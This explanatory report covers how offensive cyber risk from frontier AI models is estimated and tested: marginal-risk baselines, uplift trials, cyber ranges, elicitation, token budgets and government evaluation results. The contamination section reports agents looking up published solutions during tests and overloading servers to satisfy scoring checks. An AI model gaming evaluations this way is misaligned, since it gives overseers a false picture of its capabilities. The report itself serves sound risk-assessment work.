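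Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario for smaller firms, and the differences between them are more worrying. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers, by as much as 70%. These differences compound because the model multiplies its factors, so the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. If the humans were, the eight scenarios that rely on simulated experts probably understate the risk. The humans were not always careful, though. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

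In the team's results, the number of attempts per attacker, which automation increases, was never the largest cause of a change in risk. The simulated experts mentioned a lack of infrastructure and the danger of attracting the police as reasons. The team's baseline for ransomware groups suggests another. By hours alone, a group of ten could make about six attempts a week, but the team halved this because a small group would struggle to manage so many at once and its members would sometimes have to wait for each other. If hours aren't the only limit, the 20% saving in the institute's example won't produce 25% more attacks.

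Murray and colleagues did not model how defenders would react, because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and they assumed that no safeguards limited attackers' use of the AI's abilities. They warned that damage per attack probably has a "fat tail", meaning that a few catastrophic cases account for much of the total, and that experts are bad at allowing for this by intuition. Multiplication also can't estimate the risk from an attack that nobody currently makes, since any multiple of zero is zero. The institute's scaling method has the same weakness, which matters for low-value targets that automation might make worth attacking for the first time.

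The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. That seems right, given nine volunteers, one scenario with human estimates and an AI that is now well out of date. The model is more useful for showing where people disagree, since a critic can dispute the figures of ten ransomware groups or 200 attempts instead of arguing about whether the risk is "high". The institute asks developers to publish their methods and assumptions for a similar reason. There is little other work to compare the model with. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, names only a few publications as the field's foundation, and this method is one of the two approaches it describes.

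### Added to what?

Murray and colleagues compared attackers who have AI with attackers who have none. For marginal risk, the institute wants the comparison to include existing models, which can give a very different result. Suppose an existing model automates 15% of the work in an attack and a new one automates 20%. With the same effort, attackers using the new model could carry out 25% more attacks than attackers without AI (1/0.8 = 1.25), but only about 6% more than attackers using the existing model (0.85/0.8 = 1.0625).

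The institute cites *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor et al., 2024) for its case for assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds. Kapoor and colleagues want anyone who claims that a model is dangerous to first consider the existing threat and the existing defences. For example, a model may write good spearphishing emails, but an email filter can catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. They also want the analysis to anticipate new defences, some of which may use the same models. In their view, blaming a new model for everything people can do with it leads to bad decisions. If attackers could do the same things with a tool they already have, withholding the model would prevent little harm and deprive defenders of its use.

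*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful but should not be the only comparison. Companies release more models every year, and each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The paper warns that total risk could then grow exponentially, and calls relying on this comparison alone a slippery slope, particularly for open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company cannot withdraw them as it could a model it hosts.

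The institute's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose ten models were released one after another, each automating another five percentage points of an attack. No single release would increase the number of attacks by more than 10%, so every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk. But after the tenth release, attackers would have automated half the work and could make twice as many attempts as at the start.

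Each side is right about a different decision. Withholding the tenth model would prevent only the last 10% increase, so its developer can fairly say that it didn't cause the doubling. But a government deciding how much to spend on defence, or whether to restrict a whole class of models, needs to know about the doubling. The dispute is hard to settle partly because "marginal" doesn't specify a baseline. Kapoor and colleagues themselves say that an analyst could compare an open release with a more restricted release of the same model, instead of with the present situation.

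A comparison can also go out of date after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) supports assessing marginal risk and treats the added risk as minimal if an open model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible. But it says a baseline at release does not settle how much harm may follow, because users can train the model further and weaken its protections. It recommends testing again after any material change, such as a change to the model's tools. It also says most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with a baseline, so developers may be claiming a low marginal risk without having measured it.

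The institute's January 2025 draft only partly answers the objection. It calls for developers to revise their estimates when conditions change and to use evidence about the real effects of proxy models, which are deployed models similar enough to a new one to help predict its risks. It also suggests recording how earlier predictions compared with what happened. Developers who did this might notice that losses were rising. But the practice on risk assessment doesn't set a baseline year or call for adding up the increases from successive models. The July 2024 draft came closer to an absolute limit because it called for each developer to define an unacceptable level of risk, but a limit for each company still wouldn't cap the total across all of them.

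A developer could avoid much of the problem by reporting two estimates of added risk, one relative to the tools available at release and one relative to a fixed year before attackers had useful AI. The second would be rough, as the ransomware figures show, but it wouldn't shrink just because a competitor had released a similar model a month earlier.

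## How is a model's offensive cyber capability measured?

Developers can't estimate added risk accurately unless they know what the model can do. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends starting with cheap, automated tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the results are worrying or unclear, the developer moves on to slower, more precise tests. The institute also recommends testing during training, after training, and again once the model is part of a product.

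### Tests that a computer can score

Question sets take the fewest resources to run. The model answers fixed questions, for instance about how network protocols work, and a computer compares the answers with a key. This tests for knowledge an attacker would need, but not for the ability to use it, because the model never has to run a command or recover from an error. Some testers let the model use tools, for instance to write and run Python code, to bring the test closer to normal use.

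In a capture-the-flag task, the model must find and exploit a weakness in a small, self-contained system to retrieve a flag. But the institute points out that these tasks involve smaller and simpler programs than real attacks do, and that people write them as entertaining puzzles with a solution. An agent that knows there is a flaw has a reason to keep looking, whereas an attacker studying real software may spend weeks on a part that has none.

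Testers can also ask a model to find flaws in full-sized programs. They either collect open-source code with known vulnerabilities or plant flaws themselves, then compare the model's findings with their list. This is closer to real vulnerability research, but scoring can be difficult because a computer working from the list will count a genuine, previously unknown flaw as a false alarm. A model that finds a flaw also may not be able to exploit it. BountyBench, one of the two task sets that Murray and colleagues used, has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching a flaw, so a tester can see which of these the model does well.

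A cyber range tests whether a model can link many steps into one attack. UK AISI's examples of such steps include keeping a foothold in a network, moving from one machine to another, and evading common defences. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) describes a range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Testers can count the steps an agent completes, which gives more detail than a pass or fail. However, the agent starts with access to the network and nobody defends it, so a good result is not evidence that the model could have broken in or gone unnoticed.

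### Tests that involve people

Some abilities are hard to test automatically. To find out whether a model can talk an employee into revealing a password, testers need a person, or a convincing imitation of one, to play the employee. The institute considers automatic tests of such social engineering less mature than tests of technical skill.

In an expert-led trial, a specialist uses the model on a real task and judges how much it helped. Experts can follow up surprising behaviour that a fixed test would miss, but it's hard to separate the model's contribution from theirs. UK AISI therefore thinks these trials are better for exploring than for comparing models. In one case study, it tried frontier models on its own cloud infrastructure and found misconfigurations. Methods that needed more human work, such as having a person guide the model, gave more conclusive results. An authorised attack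 on a real system is about as close to misuse as a legal test can get, but the result applies mainly to that system and those experts.

In an uplift study, researchers give the same tasks to people with and without the model and compare the results. They need to assign people to the two groups at random, because people who choose to use AI might be better or worse hackers to begin with. They also need to let the control group use ordinary tools such as search engines, or they will credit the model with help that people could have found elsewhere.

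### An uplift trial and its sequel

UK AISI commissioned such a trial from RAND, a non-profit research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, and half of them, chosen at random, had access to AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each participant worked on attack chains, which are series of tasks that together make up an attack. The three chains involved network operations, exploiting an operating system, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

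The researchers generally found no statistically significant uplift in completing a whole chain. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. The models may still have helped. In a comparison with 40 people in each group, about half of whom succeeded, the margin of error would be roughly 22 points either way, so a real 18-point gain could look like chance.

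The results on the harder chains were even less informative, because nearly everyone failed them with or without AI. The models may have brought people closer to success without raising completion rates. Aguirre and colleagues found that novices gained most on the first questions of a chain. They called this "onboarding" uplift and thought the AI had given people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Novices who finished a challenge also did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences weren't significant either. The speed comparisons also include only people who finished, and AI may have changed which people did.

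The models refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the models and their safeguards together. The result is the right measure of what a novice could do with those products at the time, but it is too low for someone who can remove the safeguards.

The same team then gave the challenges to AI agents, as reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The team used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The team's prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person intervened only to deal with stuck processes. The human participants had up to eight hours and help from 2025 chatbots.

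The sequel's models were newer and worked as agents instead of chatbots, so the two studies can't separate the effects of these changes. The sequel describes AI capabilities as of April 2026, so the trial's results were already out of date when RAND published them that May. An uplift study takes months to recruit for and run, and a developer that relied on an old one would be measuring a threat that had since changed.

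When an agent can do nearly all the work, testers also need to know whether the person using it adds anything. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) has a design that could help with this. The study gave participants in a 24-hour university-level contest an AI assistant and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. If the agents alone did as well as the assisted participants, a novice who could only start an agent would be as dangerous as one who worked with it all day.

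### Direct measurement or comparison

The institute distinguishes two ways to use a result. One is direct measurement, in which the test resembles the real task so closely that the score can be interpreted by itself. If a model finds and exploits flaws in real software, it can do at least that much for an attacker.

Tests can be less realistic when they are used to compare models than when they are used to predict real-world harm. If a new model solves 60% of a set of capture-the-flag tasks, nobody can tell from that how many hospital networks it could break into. But if the best publicly available model solves 70% of the same tasks under the same conditions, the new model is unlikely to be much better at real vulnerability discovery, which requires similar skills. That is evidence that the new model's marginal risk is low, although the existing model may itself be dangerous.

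Testers can also compare a model with people. A model that can't solve puzzles that take experts an hour probably can't find real vulnerabilities that take them weeks. Both comparisons rely on the assumption that skill at the test correlates with skill at the real task, and the institute advises developers to check this with several independent experts.

### Why failing an easy test is better evidence than passing one

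A model that fails the institute's test with short snippets of code can't do harder tasks of the same kind, but a model that passes may or may not be able to do them.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model could find serious flaws in real software. A model with that ability would pass the easy test 98% of the time, and one without it would still pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model has the ability changes as follows:

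- after a failure: (0.3 × 0.02) / (0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 2%
- after a pass: (0.3 × 0.98) / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 41%

If a model fails the easy test, the estimated probability that it has a dangerous cyber capability falls almost to zero, but a pass raises that probability only from 30% to 41%. A developer whose model passes therefore learns mainly that a harder test is needed.

This depends on a capable model almost never failing the test. If bad prompts or missing tools made a capable model fail 30% of the time, a failure would lower the estimate only from 30% to about 24%. The test also has to be easier for the model, and how easy people find it is only a rough guide. UK AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard.

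### Breadth, headroom and human time

A suite of tests needs to be broad enough to cover the range of real tasks the developer is worried about. The institute gives the example that skill at finding errors in how a program manages memory is a poor predictor of skill at finding design flaws in the systems that check users' identities. A model could have a high average score on a narrow suite yet be unable to do anything else, or a low one yet be dangerously skilled in one area.

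A test also needs tasks that current models can't solve. Once a model solves every task, testers can't tell whether the next model is slightly better or much better. To avoid this, they can add harder tasks or make existing ones harder by giving the model less information about the flaw it has to exploit.

Testers often rank tasks by difficulty using the time a human expert needs to complete them. UK AISI uses these times to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in expert time, at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes for tasks like those in the test suite.

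The human times are uncertain. UK AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and used experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12, and few people had attempted them. By May 2026, the strongest models were solving nearly all six, so UK AISI could no longer tell how long a task had to be before the models failed.

### Getting the best performance out of the model

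Attackers will try to get the best performance they can from a model, so testers have to do the same. This is called elicitation, and it can involve better prompts, further training or a better scaffold, which is the program the model works with. Without elicitation, a tester may conclude that a model lacks an ability when it only needed a more suitable scaffold.

Suppose an agent has to find a flaw in a compiled program, which people can't easily read. An expert would use a decompiler, which turns the program back into something like readable code. If the agent tries to open a decompiler and there isn't one on the machine, its failure reflects the test setup more than the model's ability. The institute suggests giving agents the tools a human expert would use, telling them which ones are available, and reading transcripts of failed attempts to see which other tools they tried to open.

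Testers can also take elicitation too far. If they keep changing the prompt until the agent solves a particular puzzle, the prompt may end up containing a hint to it. The institute therefore recommends choosing the best prompt and scaffold on a "development set" of similar tasks, and only then running the agent on a separate "test set".

A single team may still miss ways to improve a model's performance that another team would find. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from the research organisation Palisade, cites several evaluations that reported low performance for a model before later work got much better results from it. The paper proposes having many teams compete. Palisade hosted AI tracks at two live capture-the-flag events, where teams entered their own agents against each other and against people. Competition gives teams a reason to find whatever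 works, and fresh challenges make it harder to reuse an old solution. However, organisers can't control how much each team spends, so the results are better for finding out what is possible than for comparing models precisely.

Attackers can keep improving an agent after they have the model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) compares five ways to do this under a fixed computing budget, using Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a fairly small open-weight model. Fixing the budget is sensible because "the best the model can do" has no clear meaning without a limit. The institute similarly advises evaluators to account for any gap between their own resources and an attacker's.

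### More attempts and larger budgets

The simplest way to get more from a model is to let it try again. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success, which researchers call "pass@k", is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
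|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Reporting only the 10% in the second row would badly understate the danger from an attacker who could try 20 times. But repeated attempts help only if the attacker can tell which one worked. This is easy with an exploit, which can be tested on a private copy of the software. It's much harder if the agent produces 20 descriptions of possible flaws and only one is real, because somebody has to check them.

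Attempts are often not independent. An average success rate of 10% across a set of tasks could mean that the model solves every task one time in ten, or that it always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest. In the second case, more attempts would not solve any more tasks. Testers need to look at repeated runs of each task to tell the difference.

On a closely monitored network, the attacker may get only one try, and the chance of success stays at 10%. Many targets fall in between. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability d of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out, the chance of getting in before that happens is p / (p + (1 − p) × d). With p = 10% and d = 50%, this is about 18%, even if the attacker would otherwise keep trying indefinitely. Good detection removes most of the advantage of persistence, an effect that can't be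 measured by a test that allows unlimited attempts without any risk of detection.

An agent can also spend more effort on a single attempt. Testers usually cap this, often by limiting the number of turns or tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, examined whether the usual caps were too low. UK AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private tasks. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular 1,000 turns. To keep such long attempts going, they used methods such as compaction, which condenses earlier work to take up less of the model's limited memory.

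Models could solve about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled, and newer models gained more than older ones. In UK AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about five percentage points per doubling, so at that rate another five points would require a budget of 100 million tokens.

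At the 50-million limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which attackers could easily afford. UK AISI and Irregular also recommend measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs $10 and one in ten succeeds, each success costs $100, which an attacker can compare with what the victim is worth. The cost per success is high if attempts stop too early, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra spending goes only to attempts that have already gone wrong.

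*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, confirmed that the token limit matters. It included 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each and a limit of 50 million tokens. At $10 an attempt, that would cost about $3,500 per model, which is little for a company that can afford to train one. The software told the agents if they had solved a task but gave no hints about partial progress. That is fair for tasks where an attacker would also know whether they had succeeded, but it gives agents an advantage on the others. The cyber data came from earlier tests, not the study's main controlled experiment, so they are better evidence about the effect of token limits than about differences between kinds of task.

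The token cap affects long tasks most. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time a human would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. An expert would need about 20 hours to finish "The Last Ones", and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. For the best models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, without changing the models, increased the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

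UK AISI has nevertheless kept the 2.5-million limit for its published trend, because the limit lets testers compare new models with old ones and keeps scores from reaching 100%. That is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it is a poor way to decide whether a model is safe to release. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of success against budget. The low end indicates what someone with little money could do, and the high end what a well-funded group could do. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the last score is only a lower bound.

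### When a model passes for the wrong reason

Low budgets and poor elicitation make a model look weaker than it is, while contamination makes it look stronger. Many tests use old competition puzzles or well-known vulnerabilities whose solutions are public. A model may have seen the solutions in training, or an agent with internet access may look them up during the test.

CAISI found examples of the second kind in late 2025 when it searched its own test records with an AI tool and had people confirm the results. On Cybench's 40 capture-the-flag tasks, it found three cases of GPT-5 solving a task by finding a published solution and one case of o3 doing so. It found none among the less capable models. The effect on the scores was small, but if better models are also better at finding answers online, contamination will exaggerate progress from one model to the next. CAISI also found that testers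 had accidentally left one flag in a configuration file the agents could read.

Some agents satisfied the scoring program without doing the task. In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, an agent has to exploit a specific known flaw, but in some tasks the scoring program checks only whether the server has stopped responding. Several models overloaded the server instead. That might be enough for an attacker who wanted to take a website offline, but it doesn't demonstrate skill at exploiting flaws. Sperisen and colleagues noticed a related problem when one model took advantage of what another had already done to the same target. Testers can prevent this by resetting the target before each attempt.

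The institute recommends private tasks and held-out test sets. It also asks developers to exclude from training data any file containing a canary string, a unique marker placed in published test files for this purpose. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) checks older public tests by putting the questions to a model without any tools or context. If the model still answers correctly, it has probably memorised the answer.

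Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up the answers to a test, but it may also make the test unrealistic. CAISI counts information as contamination only if it would not be available in the situation that the test imitates. A criminal attacking a hospital through an old, unpatched flaw can read everything published about it, so a test without internet access would be too hard for that threat profile. A state looking for zero-days would have nothing to look up, so an agent that found the answer online would not have shown that it can discover unknown flaws.

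### Missing defenders and missing months

The most common objection to these tests is that real networks have people and software watching them. An agent can act conspicuously in an undefended range without consequence, but the same behaviour on a real network might get the attack stopped within minutes. In UK AISI's trial on its own cloud systems, the more advanced monitoring detected unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to obtain login credentials. Real networks are also larger and messier than ranges, and attackers have to get into them first. Sperisen and colleagues accept much of this and say that tests without active defenders no longer give evaluators enough information.

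Testers can also measure a model's capability against active defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) had AI agents attack and defend the same systems at once, across 23 contests. The agents succeeded more often at patching a system than at breaking into one, but the difference was no longer significant when a successful defence also had to keep the service running. This finding is more useful than another score on undefended puzzles, although a human security team might have done better or worse than the AI defenders. UK AISI also plans to add active defences to its ranges. Such tests take more resources to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are, so testers will have to say which real organisations the defenders are meant to resemble.

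The institute emphasises that tests can also underestimate a model's capability. A test lasts days or weeks, whereas attackers and security researchers around the world can experiment with a released model for months, share what works and build better scaffolds, which no testing team can reproduce. The institute suggests adding an estimate of these later gains to the measured result, with a larger allowance for a model that is very different from its predecessors. It admits that better ways to estimate these gains are still needed.

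These two errors may not cancel out, and which one matters more depends on the victim. The small manufacturer with poor security may have nobody watching its network, so an undefended range resembles it fairly well, and later improvements by attackers make the test result too low. The lack of defenders is a much more serious gap when the target is a ministry with a round-the-clock security team. A developer with only range results should therefore give them more weight as evidence about crime against poorly protected firms than about espionage against well-protected targets.

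## What have government tests of frontier models found?

Many of the most detailed public results come from UK AISI, which has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. It started by questioning chatbots, moved on to capture-the-flag tasks, and now also puts agents into simulated networks. In the United States, CAISI has published comparisons of Chinese and American models that include cyber tests. Models improved very quickly in both institutes' tests, but many of the headline numbers come from a few attempts at one network.

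### "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company

UK AISI's best-known cyber range has about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of a network). The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To reach it, the agent must scan the network, exploit weak software, steal login credentials, move between machines and work out how some compiled programs function. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the attack has 32 steps and is about 20 hours' work for a human expert. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, which let researchers score unfinished attempts.

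The agent's software is fairly simple. The model plans an action, carries it out, reads the result and plans again. It can use Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and some extra cyber software. Each attempt is limited to 100 million tokens. An attempt of that length with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost roughly $85 at advertised prices, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

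No model had finished the range before April 2026, when UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so UK AISI expected it to do better with a higher limit. It also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any task at that level before April 2025.

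Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical machinery. But it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test provides little evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

A month later, UK AISI reported on a later checkpoint of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A developer that tested only an early checkpoint could therefore underestimate the model it released. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

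UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had completed the range by July, the best two in 6 and 7 of their 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in one attempt in ten and averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models.

The Last Ones has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off an alert, and its designers deliberately included a path to the database. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems by itself once it had access to the network. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

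### What ten attempts can establish

Three successes in ten attempts do not mean that the model would succeed 30% of the time. If its true success rate were 7%, it would still complete three or more attempts in slightly under 3% of such tests. If the rate were 65%, it would complete three or fewer about as rarely. Statisticians usually rule out only rates that would make the result even more surprising than this, which leaves a range of about 7% to 65%. This is the exact 95% interval. The intervals below follow from the published counts:

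| Model | Results published | Completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Best closed model by July | July 2026 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

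The two versions of Mythos Preview may have been equally good on this range. If they were, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would still appear about 37% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The same test gives about 21% for the gap between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview, and about 1% for the gap between Opus 4.6 and the newer version, which is harder to explain by chance.

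The average number of steps is more informative than the number of completions because it also counts progress in failed attempts. A model that always stalls at step 31 and one that always stalls at step 2 would both have zero completions. But steps differ in difficulty, so the six extra steps that Mythos Preview averaged over Opus 4.6 could reflect one hard obstacle that it sometimes overcame.

Even one success shows that an attack is possible. If Mythos Preview's true success rate were 7%, the bottom of its interval, an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer can therefore decide whether the model is dangerous on undefended networks without knowing whether the true rate is 20% or 50%.

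More attempts would give a more precise rate. At the Opus price, 100 attempts would cost about $8,500, and if 30 succeeded, the interval would narrow to between 21% and 40%. However, that rate would still apply to only one network with one set of weaknesses. The newer Mythos Preview's lower score on Cooling Tower suggests that success may vary from one network to another, so testers would probably learn more by spending the money on additional networks.

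### How quickly time horizons have grown

UK AISI also tracks progress through the 80% time horizons that it estimates from a larger set of shorter tasks. It fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the most capable models at each date. If the horizon doubles every D months, then after t months:

new horizon = old horizon × 2^(t/D)

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that models' time horizons were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised this to every 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. A year of progress would raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one.

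The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends. UK AISI said it was unclear whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

Researchers outside government have found similar rates. UK AISI calculated from data by METR, a non-profit, that time horizons for software engineering have doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, tested hacking tasks with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

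| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | × 2.8 |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | × 5.9 |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | × 4.3 |
| METR's software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | × 7.2 |

The horizons aren't directly comparable. Lyptus estimated about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, but it required success only half the time, and a lower required success rate gives a longer horizon.

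UK AISI warns that it fitted its curve to only a few models, and to even fewer for the earlier estimate. Some of the apparent acceleration between November and February may therefore be noise. UK AISI also checked whether the newer figure depended on any one model. Removing a single model moved the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5 months.

That check doesn't catch errors in the human times. If the experts' times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If only the times for long tasks were wrong, the trend would be wrong as well. UK AISI has the fewest human timings for long tasks, and the estimates for the newest models depend on those tasks most. The tasks also cover only some of the skills an attacker needs. UK AISI's description of the curve as an imperfect model and not a prediction is sensible given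 these problems.

### Models have outgrown the older tests

By May 2026, testers could hardly tell the best models apart by their results on the shorter tasks. Even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved the six longest of these tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so for five of them, and for the sixth once testers removed the cap. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes the same problem, known as saturation, in many benchmarks for specific cyber tasks. The company now also measures long attack chains.

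Within a few months, the best models went from never solving The Last Ones to solving it routinely. It is still useful for testing weaker models, as the Kimi K3 result shows, but it could soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest ones. UK AISI had expected this in April, when it said that ranges without defences would no longer be hard enough.

AISI then spent five months building a more secure range, called Zero Energy, with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the security design. The range imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), its corporate, management and research systems are in separate Active Directory forests, which are groups of Windows machines and accounts with their own logins and permissions. The network also has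 a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection, software that monitors each machine for suspicious activity.

Agents started on a Kali Linux machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. They had to recover the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password for the research systems. UK AISI gave them only this objective and had not planted a route for them to find.

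UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy simulation in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical fault. These small samples are enough to show high reliability on this network, because the exact 95% confidence intervals for the success rates start at about 74% and 72%.

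Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably for its fastest or first run. Every completed run succeeded, so each success cost about as much as a single run, which is very little for a criminal group, let alone a state.

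UK AISI also noted that the models formed hypotheses about the secured services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. UK AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The behaviour is more worrying than another high score, because an agent that can only recognise familiar weaknesses is much less dangerous to a company that has fixed them.

A mistake in the router's configuration gave the models an advantage that UK AISI hadn't intended. They could make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. UK AISI calls the results a lower bound on the models' abilities, since better scaffolds, larger budgets or human help could improve them. That is fair for an attacker who already has this kind of access, but the test doesn't establish it for one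 starting outside. UK AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

Other choices made the network easier to attack. UK AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it did not work well in the simulation. No security team was watching the network to notice and stop the attack during the 15 or 42 hours. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations use.

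GPT-5.6 Sol's failure under the same conditions is better evidence of progress than the comparison with Mythos Preview in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The article presents the results as evidence that the Astra models are far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but UK AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, and the results it has reported for Mythos Preview are from other ranges.

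Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

### CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models

CAISI began publishing evaluations of Chinese models in September 2025, starting with DeepSeek. It next tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, on cyber, software engineering, science and mathematics. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics.

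Two CAISI evaluations in 2026 rated models' overall capability. CAISI (2026) published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, and placed it about eight months behind the frontier across several fields, according to the news site AI Research Verified. In July, CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, an American model from December 2025.

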